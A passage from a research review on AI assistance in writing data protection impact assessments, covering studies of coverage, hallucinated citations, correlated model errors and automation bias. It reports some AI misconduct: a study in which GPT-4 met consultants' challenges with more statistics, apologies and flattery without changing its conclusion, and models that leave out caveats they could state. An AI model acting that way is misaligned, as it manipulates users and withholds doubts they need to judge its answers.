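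AI answers are less reliable when the question contains a mistake. One benchmark question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and explained how to comply. A legal expert independent of the benchmark wrote 71 more GDPR questions, 26 with a false premise. GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to those 26, about twice its rate on general questions. Developers who have misunderstood the law are likely to repeat the mistake in their prompts, so chatbots may be least likely to correct the developers who most need it.

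Commercial legal research tools also search for sources before answering. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. Some of the legal tools were sold as free of hallucinations. The evaluation covered older products and legal research in general, so its figures are a poor guide to how a current tool would answer a question about Article 35.

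Newer models have not always been better. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their legal citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also put more citations in each document, which leaves more to check. These rates come from legal filings, where invented citations are usually court cases. They may not apply to DPIAs, which mostly cite legislation and regulators' guidance.

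### What nobody has tested yet

The newest models in the tests of privacy reviews are GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No published test of such reviews appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well find more of the experts' risks than the models in PIA-Bench did, and the PrivacyAkinator result suggests that models can cover some of the missing subjects when prompted. But invented citations rose with GPT-5.1, which is a reason to test newer models rather than assume they do better.

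More importantly, none of these studies checked whether a model's statements about the product were true. Zheng and colleagues matched risks and mitigations with an agency's list, Bücheler and colleagues counted fields, and the legal tests compared answers with legal texts. A false retention period like the one in the fitness-app paragraph could have gone unnoticed in all of them. To measure such errors, someone would need access to a real system and would have to compare the draft with it line by line.

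## Are privacy reviews written with AI help better or worse than those written without it?

A model that finds only half of the issues experts find can still improve a review if the writer would have found fewer, which seems to be common among people without privacy training. In two controlled studies from 2026, novices wrote fuller or better-rated reviews with an AI tool than with a worksheet. However, both tools lead the user through the work step by step, and neither study included people who just pasted in a chatbot's answer.

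### Reviews before chatbots

Nobody seems to have graded a large sample of privacy reviews written before chatbots. The closest large-scale evidence comes from public privacy policies. Unlike a review, a policy contains no risk analysis, but in a small company the same developer often writes both.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It a Trap?*, collected 46,472 policies from Android apps and estimated that about 20.1% could have come from online generators, which turn a developer's answers to a questionnaire into a policy. In May 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, they used ten generators to write policies for three invented apps. The results did not fully comply with the GDPR or with the Californian and Brazilian privacy laws. By far the most popular generator was free, needed no account and had fewer than ten questions, and its provider did not claim that it complied with the GDPR.

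In *PrivacyFlash Pro*, Zimmeck, Goldstein and Baraka found that privacy policies from popular generators often did not match what the apps did. This is partly because a generator relies on developers to answer questions about their own apps correctly.

Generated privacy policies may be better than what the same people would have written alone. Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2025), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, found that 18% of local Swiss websites openly used a generator, and that generated policies were up to 15 percentage points more likely to contain a given disclosure, such as the right to have data erased. They measured coverage by checking whether a policy mentioned each item, so a generated policy could mention every item and still misdescribe the website.

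The best baseline for privacy reviews is a small study that Li and colleagues ran before they built PrivacyAkinator. They watched 12 novices, mostly students, assess a product with NIST's PRAM worksheets and no AI. One participant spent ten minutes on data collection, rushed the rest and missed that the product disclosed data to third parties. He also left out deletion and access control, although he saw why they mattered as soon as the researchers raised them. Others thought of user consent but forgot to write it down because the worksheet had no prompt for it. Participants could also score the same risk very differently. For example, one scored a loss of autonomy from surveillance at 7 and another at 26.

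Models leave some of these gaps too. Both novices and models tend to skip deletion and access unless prompted, so a tool that prompts for each topic could help with either.

### Expert ratings of reviews written with Privy

*PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called Privy with 24 people who build consumer AI products but are not privacy experts. Users describe a product, consider its possible uses and misuses, list the risks, and plan how to reduce them. The researchers made two versions with the same steps: a Google Docs template, and a version that added suggestions from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They randomly assigned 12 people to each.

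Participants assessed one of two product ideas, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that lets people choose who sees a post by typing, for example, "+friends in music groups, -relatives". They had 25 minutes to describe the three risks they thought most important, out of 12 types, and 15 minutes to plan a response.

In the LLM version, the model suggested uses and misuses and wrote an example of each type of risk. Participants had to rate a suggested risk for relevance and severity before including it. For the response plan, the model gave only open questions, such as how users might limit or delete the data collected about them, and participants had to answer them themselves.

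Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. At least two experts read each report. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), where 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree".

| Mean expert rating | LLM version | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Risk could do significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
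| Plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| Plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The LLM version did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The average rating for the plans moved from the "disagree" half of the scale to the "agree" half. The largest gain was in how specific the plans were to the product, where ChatGPT's answers were weakest in the developer study. Privy may do better here because it makes people describe the product's uses and data before it suggests any risks.

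Participants' own ratings barely reflected this difference in quality. The two groups gave their versions almost identical usability scores, 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100, and found them about equally useful. Across both groups, participants judged their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks, but experts rated how well the plans addressed the risks at only 3.86 on average. A writer's satisfaction with a review is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

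### What the Privy ratings leave out

Everyone wrote up exactly three risks, so the experts could not penalise a report for leaving out a fourth. A report with three relevant and severe risks could score well even if it missed the worst one. The study therefore measured the quality of the selected risks but not coverage.

The study by Lee and colleagues did not measure correctness in this report's sense either. Its "correctness" rating refers to whether the description of a risk fits the category the participant chose. The products existed only as short descriptions, so there were no database settings or contracts to check statements against.

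Fluent writing may also have raised the ratings. Participants could put GPT-4.1's risk descriptions directly into their reports, and of the four ratings for risks, clarity showed the largest effect. Fluent AI writing is a weaker explanation for the plans' ratings, because the model supplied only questions and participants wrote the answers themselves. The plans' ratings still rose by at least as much as the ratings for relevance and severity. The plans are probably the study's best evidence that AI help improved people's own thinking, although experts read each plan together with its risks, and clearer risks could have made the plan look better.

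Some participants accepted suggestions without changing them. Others edited them or used them as a starting point, and one dismissed the advice to "obtain consent" as too obvious to deserve credit. Lee and colleagues do not report how many participants did each, or whether the unedited risks got lower ratings.

Several participants worried about the model's effect on their judgement. One wrote down ideas before looking at the model's questions, to avoid being biased by them. Another warned that someone with less experience "may actually just be like, sure, this looks good, and accept".

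### Coverage with and without PrivacyAkinator

Li and colleagues measured coverage directly in a test of PrivacyAkinator with 24 novices. Each person assessed one product with the tool and another with the PRAM worksheet for describing a system's design, in random order. The products were based on real cases, such as Zoom's attention tracking and the retailer Target's predictions of which customers were pregnant. The researchers compared the finished worksheets with the list of key privacy decisions they had used to test the models.

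| Average per participant | PRAM worksheet | PrivacyAkinator |
|---|---|---|
| Key decisions covered | 42.6% | 89.3% |
| Design decisions recorded | 12.9 | 28.9 |
| Time taken | 35.8 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

The paper's headline claim is that developers identified "47% more key decisions in 73% less time". The time figure is right, but coverage was 47 percentage points higher with the tool (89.3% versus 42.6%), which is a relative increase of about 110%. The headline therefore understates the result.

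Average coverage was higher with the tool for every product, ranging from 79% to 94%, compared with at most 49% with the worksheet. Participants also reported less mental effort, with the median rating falling from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale.

However, the software wrote part of what the researchers counted. PrivacyAkinator expands a short description into a list of features, presents up to 25 multiple-choice questions, and puts the answers into the worksheet. In the Zoom example, the model filled in that the product would track attention by checking which window was open, although it could also have used the webcam. Users can edit these assumptions, but a hurried developer may click past them without realising that they are accepting a privacy decision. The 89.3% therefore describes the finished document, which the developer may not fully understand.

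Participants were also designing a system from a short description rather than reviewing a real product, so they could choose any retention period that seemed sensible. In a DPIA for an existing product, the retention period would be a factual claim that could be wrong. Li and colleagues caution that better coverage may not lead to correct privacy decisions.

One participant had felt limited when "just imagining things from scratch" with the worksheet and liked that the tool gave them something to build on. But they also said that answering the tool's questions could make people "shut off the thinking part" of their brain and not explore beyond the questions. Both reactions make sense, because the questions covered far more than most novices would have thought of, so there seemed little reason to keep looking once they ended.

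### More real threats found, more false ones accepted

In an earlier experiment, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) tested whether people can tell real security threats from made-up ones with a chatbot's advice. They gave 41 master's students in computer science descriptions of two common software tasks, with a list of ten threats for each, and asked them to pick out the real ones. The researchers had made up half of the threats, for example by describing an attack that the system's protections would block.

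Some students could ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) about each threat. Others had a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves through a system, and the rest had both or neither. The last column of the table below is the sum of the real threats a group accepted and the false ones it rejected.

| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
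|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| ChatGPT and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with only ChatGPT caught two more real threats than students with no help, but they also accepted 1.6 more false ones, so their overall accuracy was almost the same. Students with both ChatGPT and the diagram did little better than guessing, which would give ten correct judgements. Mbaka and Tuma do not explain that result, and with about ten students per group, it may be partly due to chance.

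All 21 students who had ChatGPT took its first advice. They also knew less about security than the other students, which could explain some of their mistakes. Mbaka and Tuma planned this study as a pilot for a larger experiment with practitioners, but they do not appear to have published final results from that experiment as of December 2026. The pilot also used a model now several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

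In a privacy review, it might be worth accepting a few false threats to catch more real ones. A false threat takes up some of the team's time or leads to an unnecessary safeguard, while missing a real one can hurt people. But the experiment covered only false threats. A chatbot's draft can also contain false reassurance, such as the claim that the fitness app deletes location data after 30 days, and accepting that is much worse because it hides a real problem.

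### A higher floor and a narrower search

The case for AI help is strongest when no expert is available. A startup without privacy staff has to choose between a novice with a worksheet and a novice with an AI tool, and the published evidence clearly favors the AI tool. AI help also seems to improve the weakest reviews most. With PrivacyAkinator, coverage varied less between participants. In the Privy study, ratings of the plans' specificity varied about half as much with the LLM version, though this may be partly because scores bunched near the top of the scale.

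Two studies with 24 participants each are weak evidence, especially since the people who built the tools ran both. Most privacy aids for developers have even less evidence to support them. Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage (2025) reviewed research on such aids and kept only studies in which developers, or students with a software background, had used the aid. Their first search returned 7,428 publications, of which 22 qualified.

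AI help could plausibly narrow what a privacy review covers, but nobody has measured this effect. PrivacyAkinator draws many of its questions from news articles about privacy, mostly from American and British outlets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may overlook fields that get little news coverage, such as industrial surveillance. A developer of a system that monitors factory workers could answer all 25 questions, think the review was complete and miss the main problem. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to plant a serious issue that the tool does not ask about, then compare how often people find it with and without the tool.

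People without AI narrow their search too. In the first PRAM study, a software engineer wrote in detail about how a voice assistant stores data but overlooked how often it listens for the word that activates it. The risks a tool misses are probably less serious than those a novice would miss alone. The opposite could easily be true for an experienced reviewer, and neither study tested experts.

### Why free chat may do less

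These results should not be applied to developers who paste in free-form chatbot answers. In PrivacyAkinator, the model generates questions, such as who receives the data, and a developer who knows the product answers them. The fitness app's developer, for example, could answer that employers do. When someone asks a chatbot to write the whole risk section, the model has to come up with both the questions and the facts about the product.

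The evidence on free-form chat is weaker and more mixed. Developers in the ChatGPT study typically added more items with the chatbot than with the web, but nobody graded those items for correctness. The three models that Li and colleagues prompted directly covered about half of the key decisions, only a little more than the novices did with the worksheet. This comparison is rough because the models faced 30 cases and the novices only four. Still, it suggests that developers who paste a chatbot's answer will gain much less coverage than PrivacyAkinator's users did.

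## How do the model's gaps and errors carry over into the document?

A review that consists only of a pasted answer has the same coverage and correctness as that answer. Many writers also add a point of their own or check a few sentences, and the simple formulas below illustrate how much this can improve a review. The formulas were devised for this report. Nobody has tested them on real privacy reviews, and several of the inputs are assumptions.

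### Coverage from one search or two

Suppose the chatbot raises a share q of the system's real issues, and the person would find a share h without it. If the person just pastes in the chatbot's answer, the document covers a share q of the issues, whatever h is, because the person never uses their own knowledge.

Now suppose the person also searches the system for issues, without relying on the chatbot's list. The chatbot has missed a share 1 − q. If the person finds those issues as easily as any others, they catch a share h of them, and (1 − q)(1 − h) stay missing. That gives:

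coverage = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)

In the developer study, 30 ChatGPT conversations contained 167 mentions of the ten planted issues, or 5.6 issues per conversation, so q is about 0.56. If h is 0.4, close to the 43% of key decisions that novices covered with a worksheet in the PrivacyAkinator study, two independent searches would together find about 73% of the issues.

An answer can mention an issue without treating it correctly. In 25 conversations, for example, ChatGPT suggested introducing a retention period, but a DPIA has to give the period that the company actually applies. If half of the mentions led to correct treatment, a pasted answer would treat fewer than three of the ten issues correctly. Many conversations also ran over several prompts, so a single answer would probably mention fewer than 5.6 issues.

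### When both searches miss the same issues

The 73% figure holds only if the person finds the issues the chatbot missed as easily as the others, and in practice the missed issues are often the harder ones. If the person finds only issues the chatbot also raised, the second search adds nothing, and coverage is only the larger of q and h. Between these two cases, the person's chance of finding each issue might be proportional to the chatbot's.

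| How the person writes the review | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Alone | 40% |
| Pastes the answer | 56% |
| Pastes and searches, but finds only what the chatbot found | 56% |
| Pastes and searches, and finds the same issues easy or hard | 68% |
| Pastes and searches independently | 73% |

There are signs of such an overlap in the developer study. ChatGPT raised location sharing, profiling and reuse of data to improve the app least often. The participants seldom discussed these issues either, according to Horstmann and colleagues: eight mentioned location sharing, seven reuse for improvement and four profiling. The comparison is limited because the participants had read ChatGPT's answers by the end.

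Usability researchers use a similar formula to predict how many design problems a group of testers will find. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that this kind of curve fitted 11 studies well. A later paper, *Why and when five test users aren’t enough*, argues that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how people differ in finding problems. The formula worked on that paper's data for simple counts, but could be highly misleading when the frequency and severity of the problems mattered. The same objection applies here, because a review that covers 73% of the issues could still miss the one that lets a stranger follow a runner home.

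Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by different teams, and take a vote on the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Course notes from the University of Washington summarise the answer as "probably not", because similar errors often arise in separately written versions.

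### Correctness after a partial check

Checking what is on the page follows different arithmetic. Let e be the share of the draft's statements that are false, v the share that the writer checks, and d the chance that a check exposes a false statement. If the writer picks statements at random and deletes the false ones they recognise, a share evd of the draft disappears. The share of false statements in what remains is:

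e(1 − vd) / (1 − evd)

Suppose a draft has 40 statements, four of them false, and the writer checks half of the statements and recognises 60% of the false ones in that half. On average, the checked half contains two false statements, and the writer removes 1.2 of them. About 2.8 remain among 38.8 statements, so the error share drops only from 10% to 7.2%. The chance of removing all four is below 1%, but a writer who has just checked 20 statements may well feel that the draft is safe.

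Effort and skill count equally here, since only the product of v and d matters. Reading all 40 statements with a 30% chance of recognising an error gives the same result as the example. The writer can catch more errors by choosing which statements to check. If three of the four false statements are among the 20 that describe the product, and the writer checks those 20, about 2.2 errors remain instead of 2.8.

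The 10% is an assumption, because no study has measured how often such drafts misstate the product. The rate could be far higher for legal statements. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and found that only about half of the legal rules the models cited in written answers were correct.

No check of the page, however thorough, can restore what is missing. When v and d are both 1, the check removes every false statement, but coverage is still no higher than q. Deleting errors can even reduce coverage. Without the false 30-day claim, the fitness-app paragraph no longer covers retention, so the writer needs to replace the claim with the true period.

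### A second chatbot as the checker

A writer who knows little about privacy might ask a different company's chatbot to check the draft. This check is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

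When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake. In the formula above, d would be low for these shared errors.

The Colombian test had similar results. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The average model scored only about 75%, so someone who didn't know which model was best would still gain from a vote. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore a little too strong.

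They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively "know" the answers. But each question had four options, and if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore gives little evidence of how much knowledge combining models could recover.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever models they used.

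Some evidence suggests that a second model helps find problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all probably written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. When a model from another company did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. Both reviewers found 41% of the errors that either one found, so each caught many that the other missed.

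However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, which makes those reviews hard to audit. Using a second chatbot is worth a few minutes, but even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

### The same blind spots in many organisations

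If many organisations paste from the same few models, their reviews will have similar gaps. ChatGPT mentioned location sharing in a fifth of the developers' conversations. If 100 companies whose apps share location data each pasted an answer with the same chance of mentioning it, about 80 reviews would miss the issue. A hundred people working without a chatbot might do no better on average, but their gaps would probably vary more, and a problem one company found could become known to the others.

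The clearest evidence of a shared gap in privacy reviews comes from PIA-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues found that five models missed 91.2% of access and redress risks overall. Every model had this weakness, because even if one had made all the successful matches, it would still have missed 56% of these risks. However, three of the five models derive from the same Qwen family, and all five were small or cheap.

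Stronger models can share gaps too, at least in medicine. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 1,586 questions based on cancer treatment guidelines. For 35.7% of the questions, none of the models gave a correct answer, so switching between them would not have helped. Many of these failures occurred when the models chose which guideline pathway applied to the patient, before any reasoning within it.

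Most of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed answer, while a privacy review is open-ended. Some researchers have argued that models also give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts, which they call the "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the measured similarity could come from answering the same prompt, though a smaller effect remained. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but the rest contained many other ideas. Changing the prompt made answers more varied. A model may therefore be able to raise less common privacy issues, but a developer who asks once and pastes the answer will usually get the common ones.

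The same gap can affect a person at several organizations. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studies what it calls outcome homogenization, where many decision-makers fail the same individual. In its experiments, shared training data often had this effect, while shared base models did not always. Similarly, someone with an error in their records might find that their bank, landlord and employer all lack a procedure for correcting it, because none of the three privacy reviews covered corrections.

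Economists and philosophers have debated what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, mostly in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate for each user alone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that several common objections fail. They argue that if every employer ranks applicants the same way, an applicant rejected by the first employer may still get the next job, because the top candidate has already taken the first one, and the number of people left without work stays about the same.

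That reassurance does not apply to privacy reviews, because nothing limits how many companies can miss the same risk. Hedden and Raghavan accept that losing independent information is a real drawback when the shared algorithm is no better than the alternatives. But they point out that a single system's faults may be easier to detect and remove. If tests show that a popular chatbot neglects redress, its developer could improve thousands of later reviews with one change. Finding and fixing the same weakness in thousands of separate writers would take much longer.

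### When pasting is still the better option

Pasting covers more issues than working alone whenever q is larger than h. In the developer study, participants had used all three sources by the time they finished, yet the average finished document contained 2.8 of the ten planted issues, half as many as came up in the average ChatGPT conversation.

With the assumed values, a pasted 40-statement draft mentions 1.6 more of the ten issues than the person would find alone, but it contains four errors. Whether the draft is worth using depends on the kind of errors, because one that gives false reassurance does far more harm than one that adds an unnecessary safeguard.

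The benefits of pasting in unverified answers outweigh the risks when little can go wrong, as with a sports club's sign-up form that collects names and email addresses for one event. Without the chatbot, the club might not write a review at all. This seldom applies to a DPIA, which concerns high-risk processing.

Even then, the person can spend ten minutes before opening the chatbot listing who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. This list and the chatbot's answer may overlap on general privacy issues, but much less on facts about the product. For example, a developer who has seen the fitness app's contracts with employers can add the weekly activity reports to the review.

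## Why do people accept AI answers without checking them?

Some people don't check an AI answer at all, for example because they would have to fix any errors they found. Others check it but miss errors, for example because they don't know enough to recognise a false statement. A developer who reads nothing may therefore submit the same privacy review as one who reads every line without understanding the law. Nearly all the experiments on these causes come from outside privacy work, mostly from medicine and from online studies with paid participants.

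### Earlier research on automation

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained over-reliance as a matter of attention. People with several things to watch give less attention to a machine that seems reliable. Okumura (2026) recounts in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when their workload is high. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, centred on software that advises clinicians, found that relying too heavily on such advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgements.

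Accepting a machine's output without checking it makes sense most of the time, because a pilot who kept rechecking a reliable instrument would have less attention for everything else. But when the machine fails, users make errors of both omission and commission, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A developer can read a chatbot's finished draft without having to watch anything else. Divided attention may still matter if other work is waiting, but it is unlikely to be the only reason developers accept the draft without checking it.

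### Wrong advice to physicians

One of the most direct tests with a chatbot took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

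Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because these scores average all six cases, the loss in the three flawed cases was about 28 points if the errors did no harm in the other three.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Part of the gap between the groups may exist because good advice helped the other group. The trial does show that physicians were still susceptible to the errors after 20 hours of training, even though using the chatbot was optional.

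The experiments in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did compare wrong advice with no advice, though with ordinary participants. People solved reasoning problems with an optional AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Accuracy rose by about 25 points with a correct AI and fell about 15 points below the baseline with a wrong one, according to the newsletter *The AI Mind Trick*. Across 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Ars Technica figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who chose to consult the assistant may have already been less sure of their own answers, which would make the acceptance rate higher than it would be for everyone.

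### The effort of correcting an error

Rejecting an answer usually creates work that accepting it does not. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work in *Bias in the Loop*, a study of 2,784 people recruited online. Participants looked at tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it.

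People who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, although Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak. Bengio and colleagues cite this result as an example of automation bias, but they do not mention that overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, because the extra work also made participants less willing to reject correct figures.

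The imbalance is much larger in a privacy review. Beck's participants could find the right figure on the same screen, but the fitness app's developer has to open the database settings or ask a colleague before rewriting the sentence with the chatbot's 30-day retention period. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more often when its output was harder to verify. Effort is probably a stronger cause in a DPIA than in Beck's experiment, but nobody has measured its effect in DPIAs.

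Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but the participants may also have been trying already and lacked the knowledge to do better.

### Not knowing enough to judge the answer

The errors that Beck's participants missed support that second explanation. They caught 82% of the figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 seconds against 55), so they apparently looked at the errors without recognizing them.

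People also rejected good answers because they lacked knowledge. One figure in the experiment was right, but participants had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% judged it correctly.

Legal errors in a privacy review may be more like the conceptual errors than the swapped digits, so a developer could check every statement and still miss most of the legal errors.

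A person who cannot judge an answer could still write "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because language models rarely encounter these in text and the model in the study nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

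In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI, but only 3% when they could ask the AI. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Another of the experiments also measured confidence and accuracy. Average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The fall in accuracy is partly a result of the design, since the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, because participants had no evidence for these answers except that an AI had produced them. When each correct answer earned $0.10 and each wrong one cost $0.10, people asked the AI a little less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people with the same stakes but no AI.

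Chatbot answers may harm privacy reviews more by hiding what reviewers don't know than through any single wrong answer. An entry such as "We do not know how long the supplier keeps this data" is useful in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because the next reader can see that they need to ask the supplier. When a chatbot supplies a plausible number of days instead, nobody has a reason to ask.

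### Fluent and confident wording

Many researchers suspect that fluent wording makes false statements easier to believe. The evidence is mostly indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the idea as plausible but identified no studies that tested it directly. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant versions.

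There is better evidence that a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) measured how often chatbots gave a wrong verdict on Indian contract law while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that later amendments had changed.

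The wording of a request also affects how much doubt the answer contains. Okumura gave four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When prompted for an academic assessment, the models flagged this problem in 92% to 100% of their answers, but when prompted for practical advice, they flagged it in only 7% to 18%. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship restored most of the warnings, so the models could identify the problem but usually left it out of their advice. Someone who asks for a finished risk section is making a practical request, so the draft may leave out doubts that the same model would express if asked.

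Citations can make a wrong answer convincing too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

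In 48 cases, the physician was right and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously. Still, these physicians had looked at the sources, and many changed a right answer anyway. A developer who follows a link to the GDPR and finds a real article on roughly the right subject could easily make the same mistake. Citations were a useful signal overall, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found support and 65.8% when they did not.

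Explanations do not reliably stop people from accepting wrong AI answers. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Arguing with a chatbot may even make people more likely to accept its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and found that when consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically defended it with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and did not change its conclusion. Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer, in which case defending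 a recommendation was not necessarily a fault. Both objections are fair, so the study is weak evidence that current models mislead people who challenge them.

### Time pressure

Deadlines are the most obvious reason people don't check AI answers, and they probably contribute. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with less time stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion. In their own experiment, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate after the researchers accounted for attitudes and other differences, although the simple correlation was close to zero.

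However, people over-rely on AI even when they have time. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a faulty AI lowered accuracy whether or not participants were under time pressure, while a correct AI made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. The physicians in Pakistan also had time, with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. An extra afternoon for a DPIA might therefore help mainly developers who know what to look up.

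### Favourable attitudes to AI

Of the factors Beck and colleagues measured, attitude to AI best predicted performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. People who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more incorrect figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers asked about attitudes a week before the task so that the questions would not influence it, and fewer than half of the participants answered. Those who did not answer performed much like the more favourable half of those who did.

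Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern. People who trusted AI more, and people who enjoyed effortful thinking less, followed the assistant's wrong answers more often. Neither study can establish that the attitude was the cause, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be sceptical, and sceptics may also know more about the mistakes AI makes.

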